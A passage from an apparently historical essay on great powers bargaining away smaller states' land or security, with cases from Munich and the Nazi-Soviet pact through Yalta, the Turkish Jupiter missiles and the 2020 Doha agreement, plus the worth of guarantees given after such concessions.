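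To divide its opponents, an aggressor needs to avoid harming bystanders. The tariffs targeted them, which gave people who might have let Denmark face Washington alone a complaint of their own. *Major U.S. allies in western Europe warn of 'dangerous downward spiral'* (Dazio, Leicester and Cook, 2026) reported that even politicians close to Trump objected. Italy's prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, called the tariffs a mistake. Nigel Farage, the leader of Reform UK, said they would hurt Britain but did not criticise Trump's designs on Greenland.

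The troops had gone before the tariffs, though, so the tariffs cannot explain why Europe helped in the first place. Europe probably helped at least partly because sending a few soldiers to an exercise is a much smaller commitment than mobilising against Germany. In the model, a small *d* lowers κ, so a government will act on a modest risk.

European leaders disagreed over more expensive forms of help. The European Union had prepared tariffs on €93 billion of American goods and could also have restricted American companies' access to its market. Parrock (2026), in *EU to stay 'cordial' with US after Trump's Greenland threats*, describes President Emmanuel Macron of France as willing to use the stronger measure and the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, as anxious to avoid escalation. Adl and Williams argue that alliances are bad at restraining their strongest member because each of the others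 wants someone else to bear the burden of confronting it. The split between Macron and Merz is consistent with that argument, but the EU never had to decide.

Trump ruled out force in a speech at Davos on 21 January, and hours later dropped the tariffs after talks with NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte. It is unclear how much European unity contributed to his reversal. Fortune (2026) reported that the tariff threat had set off a mass market sell-off the day before. Ursula von der Leyen, who as president of the European Commission had reason to credit Europe, conceded that markets and American domestic politics may have played a part, but said they would not have worked without European firmness.

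After months of quiet negotiation, the three leaders signed an agreement in New York on 22 September. ABC News' *What to know about the agreement signed by President Trump* (2026) sets out the main terms. The United States may expand its base at Pituffik, open "defence areas" at two named sites and establish more elsewhere. No country outside NATO may have military installations on the island. The agreement has no end date, and it reaffirms Danish sovereignty and the Greenlanders' right to self-determination. Greenland's parliament approved it on 3 November by 16 votes to none, with seven abstentions, according to Sweden Herald's *Greenland’s Parliament Approves US Defence Agreement, Denmark to Vote on November 19* (2026). The Danish parliament approved it on 19 November by 109 votes to none, according to ABC News' *Danish lawmakers approve a security deal with Greenland and the US* (2026).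 The only remaining step was for Denmark to notify Washington formally.

Trump had said the deal would give the United States "permanent control" over the island's security, while Denmark and Greenland insisted they had ceded no sovereignty (The Irish Times, *Greenland and Denmark say US deal does not cede territory’s sovereignty*, 2026). The deal's text supports Denmark and Greenland on sovereignty. The United States still gained something from its threats, but less than the list of bases implies, because a 1951 agreement already let it station as many troops in Greenland as it liked.

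Denmark and Greenland negotiated these terms themselves, and no ally told them to accept. In Xinhua's *Danish, Greenlandic leaders welcome U.S. security deal as trust concerns linger* (2026), the Danish foreign minister, Lars Løkke Rasmussen, said the Americans had "started somewhere different from where we ended up", a claim Beneš's government could not have made about Hitler.

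## Later bargains at a third country's expense, 1939 to 2020

Between 1939 and 2020, stronger powers bargained over the land or security of Poland, China, Turkey, South Vietnam and Afghanistan. The same questions apply to each case: who threatened what, who gave way, what the smaller country lost, whether anyone consulted it, what the conceding power gained, and how long the arrangement lasted. Much of the evidence comes from the agreements and from letters and telegrams that were secret at the time.

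### Poland and the Baltic states, 1939

In the summer of 1939 Germany was preparing to attack Poland, which Britain and France had promised to defend. Hitler did not want to fight the Soviet Union at the same time. On 23 August the German and Soviet foreign ministers, Joachim von Ribbentrop and Vyacheslav Molotov, signed a non-aggression treaty in Moscow. The treaty sealed Hitler's decision to invade, according to *The German-Soviet Non-Aggression Treaty* (1939) from German History in Documents and Images.

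Stalin gave Germany his neutrality, but unlike Chamberlain he took a share of the land. A secret protocol divided eastern Europe into two spheres of influence (Seventeen Moments in Soviet History, *The Secret Protocol*, 1939). It put Finland, Estonia and Latvia in the Soviet sphere and Lithuania, at first, in the German one, and it split Poland along the rivers Narew, Vistula and San. The two governments left open whether an independent Polish state should exist, and said they would settle the question "by means of a friendly agreement". They consulted none of these countries, and the Soviet government did not admit that the protocol existed until 1989.

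Germany invaded Poland on 1 September 1939, and the Soviet Union followed on 17 September. In June 1940 the Soviet Union also took Lithuania, Latvia, Estonia and Romanian Bessarabia, as Polish History recounts. The three Baltic states had let in Soviet garrisons without a fight the previous autumn. Finland refused similar demands, fought through the winter and lost about a tenth of its territory, but kept its independence. Czechs who thought Beneš should have fought could cite Finland as an example, though Finland had the advantages of forests, deep snow and a badly prepared opponent.

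Stalin's defenders can point out that Britain and France had let Germany take Czechoslovak land at Munich to delay war. In August 1939, the two countries could not persuade Poland to let the Red Army cross its territory to fight Germany, and Soviet troops were fighting Japan on the Mongolian border. The Nazi-Soviet pact kept the Soviet Union out of the war with Germany for 22 months and moved its frontier a few hundred kilometres west.

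Germany made better use of those months. With no enemy in the east, it defeated France in six weeks in 1940, and the Soviet Union sold it oil and grain throughout. When Germany attacked the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941, it did not have to divide its forces to fight a French army. The Soviet Union's new territory hardly slowed the invasion, since German troops crossed it and took Minsk, inside the old Soviet frontier, within a week. Stalin gained more from his bargain than Chamberlain had, but he also failed to account for how much the extra time would help Hitler.

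### China, 1940 and 1941

Japan had been at war with China since 1937. After France fell in June 1940, Japan closed the railway from French Indochina, and the Burma Road, which ran from British-ruled Burma into south-western China, became one of China's few remaining supply routes. On 24 June Japan asked Britain to stop war material from being carried on it. The American secretary of state, Cordell Hull, recorded in *Memorandum of Conversation, by the Secretary of State* that the British ambassador in Washington said Japan would "at any time declare war on Great Britain" unless Britain closed the road.

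Churchill, the best-known critic of Munich, was now prime minister. On 18 July he told the Commons that Burma would block arms, ammunition, petrol, lorries and railway material to China for three months. He acknowledged that a permanent closure would "default from our obligations as a neutral friendly Power to China", but said that Britain was in a "life and death struggle" and needed time (Hansard, 1940). He was much less sure of Japan than Chamberlain had been of Hitler. When an MP asked whether the concession would win Japan's good will, Churchill replied, "I do not know at all."

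The government had chosen its concession with some care. A telegram to New Zealand a week earlier, in NZETC's *The Secretary of State for Dominion Affairs to the Governor-General* (1940), points out that the three months fell in the rainy season, when traffic on the road had dropped to a tenth of its normal level the year before. London would have preferred to limit the goods to that low level rather than ban them, which would have given Japan a public success with almost no harm to China. The ambassador in Tokyo, Robert Craigie, also thought that the prospect of reopening the road in October would make Japan listen to proposals for peace with China.

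Japan instead signed a pact with Germany and Italy in September, and on 8 October Churchill announced that Britain would not renew the closure. He told MPs that, besides the hope of a settlement in the Far East, there had been "no doubt some other reasons" for the closure, according to Hansard's *House Of Commons* (1940). A Chinese minister, quoted in the Ashburton Guardian's *May Be Reopened* (1940), said Britain must have realised that appeasement could not change Japan's hostility.

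The Spectator's *The Burma Road* took a similar view. It accepted that there had been some case in July for avoiding a new crisis in Asia, but thought the concession "only increased Japanese truculence". During the summer, the magazine's *News of the Week* had complained that the United States criticised the closure without offering Britain any practical support.

Churchill got through the summer without a war with Japan, though nobody can say whether Japan would have carried out its threat. Britain could also take back the concession, which had an expiry date and left the Burma Road in British hands. The closure covered the months when the road carried least and, in Fearon's model, barely changed China's chance of winning. The cession of the Sudetenland, by contrast, had no expiry date, and Germany held the forts from October onwards.

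The United States considered a larger bargain in November 1941. It had frozen Japanese assets in July after Japan sent troops into southern Indochina, and the freeze in practice cut off Japan's oil. On 20 November Japan proposed a temporary arrangement, and Hull's officials drafted a three-month provisional settlement in reply. The U.S. State Department's *Draft of Proposed “Modus Vivendi” With Japan*, in its 22 November version, required Japan to leave southern Indochina and keep no more than 25,000 troops in the north. The United States would unfreeze Japanese assets, though it could still control exports. It would also not "look with disfavor" on peace talks or an armistice between Japan and China.

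The draft gave Japan no Chinese land, but China would have lost the economic pressure on Japan and some of its confidence in American support.

Hull showed the drafts to the Chinese, British, Dutch and Australian representatives. In *Cablegram 1037*, Richard Casey (1941), the Australian minister in Washington, summed up the advice of everyone except the Chinese as "buy time but as cheaply as possible". China's ambassador and T. V. Soong, the personal envoy of its leader, Chiang Kai-shek, told President Roosevelt that people in China would think the United States was sacrificing them for its own purposes. Chiang also had Soong take the case for keeping the blockade directly to the heads of the army and navy departments, rather than rely on the State Department to pass on his views (Soong, 1941, *Letter to the Secretary of War from T. V. Soong*).

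In a telegram of 26 November, included in *Japanese-American relations*, Churchill left the decision to Roosevelt but asked, "What about Chiang Kai-shek? Is he not having a very thin diet?" He added that if China collapsed, the danger to Britain and the United States would grow enormously.

That afternoon Hull gave the Japanese envoys a general plan for peace in the Pacific, under which Japan would withdraw from China and Indochina. He never gave them the *modus vivendi*. One of the envoys, Saburo Kurusu, told him that Tokyo could take the reply as "tantamount to meaning the end". Japan attacked Pearl Harbor eleven days later.

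Casey could not find out whether the Chinese protest had changed Hull's mind. Roosevelt had also just heard that a Japanese convoy was sailing south from Shanghai, and Hull felt that the British had not given him enough support.

Three more months of peace would have let the United States reinforce the Philippines. Japan might also have reconsidered going to war, because in December the Red Army drove the Germans back from Moscow and a German victory began to look less certain. But Japan had asked for oil and an end to American support for China, so it might well have rejected the offer. And if the offer had broken Chinese morale, Japan could have moved a large part of its army elsewhere.

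The Chinese had their own reasons for objecting. Iwatani, in *Chiang Kai-shek and the Outbreak of War*, concludes from Chiang's diaries and papers that he wanted a war between Japan and the United States above all else. Chiang had tried to prevent a truce that would have postponed such a war, though as late as 7 December he thought it might be averted for the time being. A country in danger of being sacrificed can have good reason to want a war that its friends hope to avoid, and its friends can reasonably consider this when it warns them.

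China saw the draft before the powers had agreed on it, an opportunity Czechoslovakia never had. Its envoys could reach the president, and the British prime minister took up its case. Officials in Washington also understood that China's army was useful to them, whereas Chamberlain had not recognized that Czechoslovakia's army was useful to Britain.

### Poland at Yalta, 1945

The Red Army already occupied most of Poland when the Yalta conference met in February 1945, so nobody there threatened war over the country. Stalin wanted Roosevelt and Churchill to accept a new border and a government dominated by Polish communists.

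The Wilson Center's *Yalta Conference Agreement, Declaration of a Liberated Europe* (1945) records that Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin accepted the Curzon Line, which Britain had proposed in 1920, as Poland's eastern frontier, with adjustments of five to eight kilometres in Poland's favour. Poland lost nearly half its pre-war territory and was to receive German land as compensation. The three leaders agreed to ask a new Polish government how much German land it should have, but did not offer to consult any Polish government about the land Poland was losing.

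Poland's legal government, based in London, took no part in the Yalta conference, although its soldiers were fighting alongside the British in Italy. Under the agreement reached there, the communist-led government in Poland was to bring in other politicians and hold free elections. Once it had added a few, Britain and the United States recognised it and stopped recognising the London government. The U.S. State Department's *Statement on the Polish Question* said that the London government "no longer exists". It went on meeting until December 1990, when it gave its insignia to Poland's newly elected president, Lech Wałęsa.

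Roosevelt and Churchill got Stalin's promise of the elections, his cooperation in founding the United Nations, and his agreement to attack Japan within three months of Germany's defeat. What they gave him in return included a naval base at Port Arthur and a share in the Manchurian railways, both in China. Roosevelt promised to get Chiang's consent afterwards.

Defenders of Roosevelt and Churchill argue that the two leaders could not give away a country they did not hold. To remove the Red Army from Poland, they would have had to fight it while they were still fighting Germany and expected to need Soviet help against Japan. Roosevelt's chief of staff, Admiral William Leahy, complained that the terms on Poland were so elastic that the Russians could stretch them all the way to Washington. By Leahy's account, Roosevelt agreed and said it was the best he could do for Poland at that time.

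Critics answer that the Western leaders could have withheld their consent, which helped legitimise the new government and left the Poles who opposed it without recognised representatives. The timing also weakens the defence, because Churchill and Roosevelt had largely accepted the frontier at Tehran in late 1943, before the Red Army reached Poland, when they could at least have waited.

Even so, a refusal probably would not have made Poland freer, because Stalin would have used the same troops to impose the same line. There is a stronger case that Churchill misjudged Stalin or misled others about him. Churchill told his ministers that poor Neville Chamberlain had been wrong to trust Hitler, "but I don't think I'm wrong about Stalin". The communists rigged the election of January 1947 and ruled until 1989, and the frontier is still in place.

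Yalta was only partly appeasement, since for the most part Britain and the United States were recognising a loss that Poland had already suffered.

### The missiles in Turkey, 1962 to 1963

In October 1962 American aircraft photographed Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy imposed a naval blockade and demanded that the Soviets remove them. In return, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, publicly asked the United States to remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey, a NATO ally on the Soviet border. Fifteen of them stood at Çiğli air base, where they had become operational that March, according to the National Security Archive.

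Kennedy thought the deal would look like "a very fair trade" to any rational person. On 27 October his brother Robert told the Soviet ambassador that the Jupiters would leave within a few months, provided that Moscow kept this secret. Khrushchev announced the next day that he was withdrawing the missiles from Cuba.

The Americans still had to persuade Turkey without telling it about the bargain. They presented the removal as modernisation, since submarines carrying newer Polaris missiles would replace the Jupiters. The Turkish defence minister replied that the removal would hurt confidence in the United States and lower morale. The National Security Archive reports that by late January 1963 Italy, which also had Jupiters, had agreed, but Turkey had agreed only in principle. Burr and Nuti's *The Jupiter Missiles and the Endgame of the Cuban Missile Crisis* describes the special incentives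 the Turkish military needed in return for its cooperation.

The American government managed the handover closely. *Memorandum from John McNaughton, General Counsel, Department of Defense, to McGeorge Bundy* (1963) scheduled dismantling of the Jupiter missiles to start on 1 April in Italy and 15 April in Turkey. A Polaris submarine would visit Turkey at about the same time, with plenty of publicity, while photographers would be kept away from the Jupiters. According to the National Security Archive (2023), the air force had orders to make the missiles "unidentifiable", and its leaders did not know about the deal.

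Turkey lost little that it needed. The Jupiters stood in the open, took a long time to fuel and would have been an obvious target in the first minutes of a war. Polaris submarines were much harder to find. Khrushchev did not go on to demand other bases, and the concession would not have helped the Soviet Union win a war. He made a similar bargain himself when he agreed to take the missiles out of Cuba without consulting Fidel Castro.

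The main objection concerns trust. Criss, in *Strategic Nuclear Missiles in Turkey*, concludes that the crisis harmed Turkey's relations with the United States, and Cuba's with the Soviet Union, with regard to future security commitments. This seems right, but the damage was limited. Turkey stayed in NATO, and *Pot Pie Withdrawal*, part of a book chapter on the missiles' removal (codenamed Pot Pie by the air force), suggests that many allied representatives saw the lack of consultation as normal. Fifteen obsolescent missiles and some Turkish resentment were very minor losses compared with the risk of nuclear war.

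### South Vietnam, 1973

By 1972 the United States wanted its soldiers and prisoners back from Vietnam. North Vietnam would agree to a ceasefire only if its roughly 150,000 troops in the South could stay there. In October Henry Kissinger, President Richard Nixon's national security adviser, reached a draft agreement with Hanoi on that basis. South Vietnam's president, Nguyen Van Thieu, rejected it.

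Kissinger took 69 of Thieu's points back to the talks, and North Vietnam responded by reopening points of its own. After that, the main American aim was to make both sides accept the substance of the October draft, according to the U.S. State Department's documentary history. The United States bombed Hanoi in December to put pressure on the North, and it could press the South by cutting aid. The department's *Paris Negotiations Collapse, October 24–December 13, 1972* quotes a note Nixon wrote by hand on a memorandum from Kissinger: "If not settled—aid is cut."

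Nixon combined this threat with promises. In *Text of Letter from President Nixon to President Thieu*, Nixon (1972) tried to win Thieu over by stressing his commitment to South Vietnam. Three weeks later, in *Letter from Richard Nixon to Nguyen Van Thieu*, Nixon (1973) called the problem of the northern troops "manageable under the agreement" and repeated that refusing would be "an invitation to disaster". In another letter that January, published by the U.S. State Department, he said he had "decided irrevocably" to go ahead. The alternative for Thieu was "a total cutoff of funds to assist your country".

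Fang and colleagues' argument that a weaker state will concede to keep an ally fits South Vietnam better than Czechoslovakia, which had to give up its alliance along with its land. If Thieu signed, he could keep American money and perhaps American air support. Bui Diem, a former ambassador in Washington, described the choice to him in a report quoted in an editorial note to *Message From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs* (Kissinger, 1973). South Vietnam could refuse and take the consequences, or sign in the hope of surviving with national unity and "the promised aid from the Americans". South Vietnam signed on 27 January.

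*The U.S. Withdrawal from Vietnam, January 1973* (1973) reproduces the address in which Nixon told Americans that he had brought "peace with honor". The last American combat troops left in March 1973, and North Vietnam released 591 American prisoners. The fighting in the South never fully stopped. North Vietnamese tanks entered Saigon on 30 April 1975, 27 months after the signing of the Paris Peace Accords.

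Nixon's best defence was that Congress was close to ending the war by cutting off funding, and in the summer of 1973 it did prohibit further American combat in Indochina. By this argument, the United States would have withdrawn even without the agreement, but with no ceasefire, no return of prisoners and no commitment signed by North Vietnam. South Vietnam also had about a million men under arms and a large stock of American equipment, so its defeat was not certain.

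But if Nixon believed that Congress was about to stop paying for the war, he had little reason to think it would let him start bombing again. The threat of a cutoff therefore cast doubt on the promise he was asking Thieu to rely on. Kissinger's notes for his 1971 visit to Beijing include the line "We want a decent interval", which suggests that he could accept Saigon's defeat if it came long enough after the Americans had gone. Historians disagree about whether Nixon expected that defeat, but the terms made it much more likely because they removed South Vietnam's protector and left the attacking army in place.

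### Afghanistan, 2020

The Taliban refused to negotiate with the Afghan government, which they called an American puppet. In 2018 the United States began talks with the Taliban without the government. They signed an agreement in Doha, the capital of Qatar, on 29 February 2020. Craft (2020) had it circulated at the UN Security Council with the *Letter dated 6 March 2020 from the Permanent Representative*. The agreement's full title refers to the Taliban as the "Islamic Emirate of Afghanistan", with the qualification that the United States does not recognise this emirate as a state.

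The United States agreed to cut its force in Afghanistan from about 13,000 to 8,600 within four to five months, and to withdraw the rest within 14 months if the Taliban met conditions on terrorism. According to the Associated Press' *Read the full U.S.-Taliban peace deal* (2020), the United States would judge whether they had done so. The Taliban promised not to let groups such as al-Qaeda use the country to threaten the United States and its allies. They agreed to talk to other Afghans about a ceasefire, but did not have to declare one first.

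The Doha agreement, as published by PA-X, a database of peace agreements, also provided for the release of up to 5,000 Taliban prisoners and 1,000 from "the other side" by 10 March. The Afghan government held the 5,000 but was not a party to the agreement. The day after the signing, President Ashraf Ghani said his government had made no commitment to free them, TOLOnews reported. By September, under American pressure, it had freed nearly all of them.

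The United States also signed a document with Ghani's government on the day of the Doha agreement. PA-X's *Joint Declaration between the Islamic Republic of Afghanistan and the United States* (2020) acknowledges the deal with the Taliban and the coming reduction in American forces. The declaration gave the Afghan government its own ceremony but no part in setting the terms of that deal.

After more than 18 years of war, the United States had not beaten the Taliban and had no prospect of beating them. Supporters of the agreement could say that a government unable to survive without foreign troops should not have a veto over when those troops left. No American died in combat in Afghanistan in the 18 months after the agreement. Talks between Afghans, which the Taliban had always refused, opened in September 2020.

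Critics immediately said that the United States had conceded too much, and The Washington Times (2020) singled out the full withdrawal and the prisoner release. The Taliban refrained from attacking Americans but kept killing Afghan soldiers. They took Kabul on 15 August 2021, before the last American troops had left. In 2022 the American government's watchdog on Afghan reconstruction concluded that the most important cause of the Afghan army's collapse was the decision to withdraw, first made in the Doha agreement and then announced by President Joe Biden in April 2021. The Taliban's promise on terrorism did not hold up well either. In July 2022 an American drone killed the leader of al-Qaeda at a house in Kabul.

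Ghani's government was corrupt and divided, and might have fallen after any withdrawal. That is an argument for leaving, but it does not explain why the United States promised the Taliban that 5,000 prisoners held by the Afghan government would be released.

### The bargains compared

| Bargain | Threat | Conceding power | What the sacrificed state lost | Its part in the decision | What the conceding power got | How long it lasted |
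|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland and the Baltic states, 1939 | German invasion of Poland | Soviet Union, which took a share | Independence | None | About half of Poland, the Baltic states, a delay | 22 months |
| China, Burma Road, 1940 | Japanese war on Britain | Britain | Three months of supplies in the rainy season | None | No war with Japan that year | Three months, after which Britain reopened the road |
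| China, *modus vivendi*, 1941 | Further Japanese expansion | United States, in draft only | Nothing, but it risked losing the embargo on Japan | Saw the drafts and objected | Nothing | The United States never offered it |
| Poland, Yalta, 1945 | None stated, but Soviet troops held the country | United States and Britain | Nearly half its territory, partly made up with German land, and free elections | None for its legal government | Soviet help against Japan, a promise of elections | The frontier still stands, but Stalin's promise failed by 1947 |
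| Turkey, 1962–63 | Nuclear war over Cuba | United States | 15 missiles | Asked afterwards, and not told the reason | Soviet missiles out of Cuba | Permanent |
| South Vietnam, 1973 | Continued war with North Vietnam | United States | Its protector, with northern troops still on its land | Objected, then signed under threat | Troops and prisoners home | 27 months |
| Afghanistan, 2020 | Continued war with the Taliban | United States | Foreign troops and up to 5,000 prisoners | None in the Doha talks | An exit with few attacks on its troops | Under 18 months |

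The concessions that did the least harm were those that did not help the aggressor win the next fight. Japan gained little from the closure of the Burma Road during the rainy season, and the Soviet Union was hardly stronger without the Jupiter missiles on its border. In the more harmful bargains, Hitler gained a safe eastern frontier, North Vietnam kept an army inside the country it meant to conquer, and the Taliban got thousands of fighters back. Fearon's model predicts this pattern, although seven bargains are far too few to test it.

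The conceding power's distance from the aggressor also mattered a great deal. The Soviet Union shared a border with Germany, the aggressor it had helped, and suffered a far worse invasion than the one it had avoided. The United States could leave Saigon and Kabul to their enemies without fighting those enemies at home. A distant power therefore has less to fear from a bad bargain, so the country it abandons can appeal less to its self-interest.

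### Which bargains people remember

These cases are famous or unusually well documented, so they can't show how often such bargains succeed. As an invented example, suppose great powers make 100 such bargains, of which 60 hold and 40 end in disaster. If historians and politicians remember 90% of the disasters but only 20% of the successes, which are quieter, they will remember 36 failures and 12 successes. They will think such bargains fail 75% of the time, when the true rate is 40%.

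Almost nobody outside Canada remembers Britain's retreat over the Alaskan frontier as appeasement, because no war followed. The record of the Cuban missile crisis is worse, because Kennedy's government worked to hide the evidence. In December 1962 a magazine article quoted an unnamed official as saying that "Adlai wanted a Munich", because Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations, had suggested trading the missiles in Turkey for those in Cuba. Kennedy had made much the same trade that October, yet letters published by the National Security Archive implicate him as the source of the attack.

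The deal stayed secret, and for a generation most people believed that Khrushchev had simply backed down when Kennedy stood firm. Theodore Sorensen, who edited Robert Kennedy's posthumous memoir of the crisis, admitted in 1989 that he had removed its explicit account of the deal.

Other omissions work in the opposite direction. When a power refuses to sacrifice a smaller state and the aggressor drops its demand, there is also no war, and few people remember the refusal. Some bargains look like successes only because the people they harmed had no voice. The Anglo-Russian Convention of 1907 kept the peace between two empires, but Iranians, whose country it divided into zones, would not call it a success. Correcting for what people forget would probably make appeasement look safer for great powers than its reputation suggests, though it might look no better for anybody else.

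### Munich as an argument for war

The best study of how leaders use such memories is Yuen Foong Khong's *Analogies at War* (1992). Khong used declassified papers and interviews with former officials to examine the American decisions in 1965 to start bombing North Vietnam and to send large numbers of ground troops to the South. In his account, analogies help leaders define the situation, judge the stakes and find a response. They also help leaders assess whether each option is likely to succeed, whether it is morally right and what dangers it carries.

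Munich shaped how Lyndon Johnson's advisers saw the stakes in Vietnam. In July 1965 Henry Cabot Lodge, who was about to return to Saigon as ambassador, asked his colleagues, "Can't we see the similarity to our own indolence at Munich?" Johnson later said that leaving Vietnam would have meant doing what Chamberlain did. Khong argues that the Korean War of 1950 to 1953 had more influence because it seemed to show that the United States could save an Asian ally by force. It also showed the risk that China might intervene, as it had in Korea when American troops approached its border.

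Sceptics say that leaders choose their policy first and then find history to justify it. Khong answers that officials used these comparisons in private, where they had less need of slogans, and that the comparisons explain which option Johnson picked. Containing communism could have justified much heavier bombing, but the memory of China's entry into the Korean War explains why he escalated gradually. This argument is convincing about how Johnson fought but is weaker evidence about why he fought at all, because a president who feared for his country's credibility, or for his own at home, might have gone to war without thinking of Munich.

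George Ball, one of Johnson's advisers, argued from the French defeat at Dien Bien Phu in 1954 that the United States would lose in Vietnam as well. The others replied that America was not France. Khong explains this with psychological findings that people pick an example that looks similar on the surface and comes easily to mind, then discount evidence against it. Johnson also lacked an important example, because Kennedy had told only a few advisers about the deal over the missiles in Turkey and had not told Johnson, his vice-president.

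Munich had come up in the Cuban crisis too, when General Curtis LeMay, the head of the air force, wanted to bomb the island and told Kennedy that a blockade would be "almost as bad as the appeasement at Munich". If Kennedy had taken his advice, American aircraft would have attacked an island that was later found to have had nuclear warheads on it already.

The comparison has sometimes led to better decisions. When North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, Harry Truman thought of Manchuria, Ethiopia and Austria, where aggressors had met no resistance and gone on to attack others. He sent troops, and South Korea survived. Trouble came later that year when he let them advance towards the Chinese border, a decision for which the 1930s were not a useful guide.

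In July 1956 Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, nationalised the Suez Canal. The British prime minister, Anthony Eden, who had resigned as Chamberlain's foreign secretary in 1938, compared him to Mussolini. The French prime minister, Guy Mollet, compared a book of Nasser's to *Mein Kampf*. Britain and France invaded with Israel, and withdrew when the United States refused to support the pound. Egypt kept the canal, ran it competently and compensated the shareholders. Nasser's aims for the canal, at least, turned out to be limited, though Eden had concluded otherwise, mainly from his memory of Mussolini.

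American presidents used the argument twice against Saddam Hussein of Iraq. "Appeasement does not work," George H. W. Bush said in August 1990, six days after Iraq had invaded Kuwait. The comparison had some force, because Iraq had just seized a neighbour and its oil. In March 2003 his son George W. Bush, giving Saddam 48 hours to leave Iraq, recalled that some people in the twentieth century had chosen to appease murderous dictators. Tony Blair, the British prime minister, made a comparison with the 1930s in the Commons the next day, though he acknowledged that such comparisons could be glib. Waiting had been dangerous in 1938 because Germany was getting stronger, whereas Iraq had spent twelve years under sanctions while its army shrank. The invaders found none of the weapons stockpiles that were supposed to make delay risky.

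## Guarantees to the state that gives way, from Czechoslovakia to Ukraine

Czechoslovakia in 1938 and South Vietnam in 1973 each received a promise of protection when they gave way, but neither was protected. A guarantee in this sense is a promise to defend what is left of the sacrificed state, usually made by a power that has just decided not to defend all of it.

### Why the promise is hard to believe

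A great power that presses a smaller state into concessions has good reasons to offer it a guarantee. The smaller state's leaders can accept a loss more easily if they can tell their people it is the last one, and the great power's domestic critics find it harder to call the bargain a betrayal. The aggressor may also hesitate before demanding more. But the guarantor gets the first two benefits as soon as the parties sign, whether or not it ever keeps its word, so it has little reason to make the promise precise.

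In a simple model, a guarantor fights for a smaller state only if *pv* is greater than *k*, where *v* is the value it places on the state's survival, *p* is the probability that fighting would save the state, and *k* is the harm a war would do to the guarantor. With invented numbers, let *v* be 50, *p* 0.6 and *k* 40. The expected benefit of fighting is 30 and the harm is 40, so the guarantor concedes. The concession gives the aggressor forts or high ground, which lowers *p* to 0.4 and raises *k* to 50. If the aggressor returns, the expected benefit is only 20 and the harm is 50. The guarantor has therefore promised to fight when the harm exceeds the benefit by 30, although it would not fight when the difference was 10.

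This is a commitment problem. Everyone wants the guarantee to be believable on the day of signing, but the guarantor will later do better by breaking it. Breaking an explicit promise may damage the guarantor's reputation, which would offset part of what it gains. A second attack may also convince the guarantor that it will be attacked next. In that case *v* might rise to 150, which makes fighting worth 60, and the guarantor would keep its promise out of self-interest. It can also commit itself in advance by stationing troops in the smaller country, so that any new attack kills the guarantor's own soldiers.

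### The Munich guarantee

In the annex to the Munich Agreement, as the Czech Ministry of Foreign Affairs reproduces it, Britain and France offered to guarantee Czechoslovakia only against "unprovoked aggression". Italy and Germany, the country most likely to attack, were to add their guarantees after the Polish and Hungarian claims were settled.

On 4 October 1938 Thomas Inskip, a Cabinet minister, told the Commons that Britain's guarantee to Czechoslovakia was not technically in force, because nobody had drawn up the treaty. But he said the government felt a moral obligation "to treat the guarantee as being now in force", and would feel bound to take all steps in its power if the country were attacked.

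Meanwhile, the frontier Britain was promising to protect was moving. The historian Anthony Adamthwaite writes that the German members of the international commission had orders to make the ceded areas match Hitler's Godesberg demands "in principle". Bonnet, the French foreign minister, told his ambassador to accept this rather than wreck the agreement.

Hitler disliked the guarantee from the start. On 18 October he told the departing French ambassador, André François-Poncet, that Britain and France had been wrong to promise to guarantee the frontiers before anyone had defined them, according to the ambassador's report in *The Franco-German Declaration of December 6th, 1938*, a collection of French diplomatic documents. Two weeks later Germany and Italy settled the Hungarian claim at Vienna, and Poland already had Teschen. The condition in the annex was now more or less met, but neither Germany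 nor Italy gave its guarantee.

Britain was also backing away from its guarantee. On 24 November British ministers told the French in Paris that they could accept only a joint guarantee, not a separate promise by each power. The two governments agreed that nobody would have to help Czechoslovakia unless three of the four guarantors took part. If Germany attacked, Italy could therefore release Britain and France from any duty to fight by staying out.

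One can defend this as honest, because Czechoslovakia had lost its forts, Britain had no means of reaching it, and a vague promise to do the impossible would have been worse. But the British public and the Czechs had heard Inskip's version of the guarantee instead.

In December Ribbentrop, the German foreign minister, told Bonnet he would re-examine the question when he got back to Berlin. The new French ambassador, Robert Coulondre, reported in mid-December that a Czech diplomat had described his country as "now nothing more than a province". A week later, on 21 December, Coulondre asked Ribbentrop's deputy, Ernst von Weizsäcker, whether anything had come of the re-examination. Weizsäcker smiled and asked whether the matter could not "be forgotten". He wondered whether a German guarantee would not be enough, since Germany was now predominant in the area.

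France published these papers after the war had begun, and it had an interest in choosing ones that showed German bad faith and French loyalty. But Weizsäcker's remark matches what Germany did. When Britain and France asked formally in February 1939, Berlin replied that it first had to await "a clarification of the internal development of Czechoslovakia". *The French Yellow Book*, the wartime collection, dates French doubts about German sincerity to that month. In a question recorded in Hansard's *HC Deb 15 March 1939 vol 345 c380* (1939), the MP Arthur Henderson described Mussolini as also setting a condition, that Czechoslovakia first become neutral.

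### The occupation of March 1939

Germany was helping to bring about the internal development it said it was waiting for. In October 1938 Hermann Göring met Slovak politicians who wanted independence, and noted that a Czech state without Slovakia would be "even more completely at our mercy". *The Czechs* (Cameron, 2026) points out that the quarrel between Czechs and Slovaks was real, and some historians treat this nationalism as the direct cause of the country's collapse. Prague dismissed the Slovak prime minister, Jozef Tiso, on 10 March 1939. Hitler received him in Berlin on 13 March, and the Slovak parliament declared independence the next day.

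That night the Czechoslovak president, Emil Hácha, went to Berlin, where Göring threatened to bomb Prague. Hácha signed a statement placing the Czech people in Hitler's hands, and his government ordered its troops not to resist. German forces began the occupation at six in the morning on 15 March.

In the Commons that afternoon, Chamberlain quoted Inskip's pledge in full and explained why it no longer applied (Hansard, *HC Deb 15 March 1939 vol 345 cc435-555*, 1939). He said Britain had tried and failed to agree the terms of a guarantee with the other three powers. The Slovak declaration had now "put an end by internal disruption" to the state whose frontiers Britain had meant to guarantee, so the government was no longer bound. He added that the occupation was not in the spirit of Munich and that Germany was, for the first time, occupying land inhabited by people with whom it had no racial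 connection, but he declined to accuse anyone of breaking faith. Britain postponed a trade minister's visit to Berlin and stopped further payments from a £10 million advance to Prague, of which the Czechs had drawn £3.25 million.

David Grenfell, replying for Labour, complained that Chamberlain had not spoken one word of tribute to the Czechs, and said that Chamberlain had merely acted as a shock absorber for Hitler's attack when he was at Munich. Another MP withdrew a question he had put down about when Britain would implement its promise, saying it would be "kinder and more dignified not to ask".

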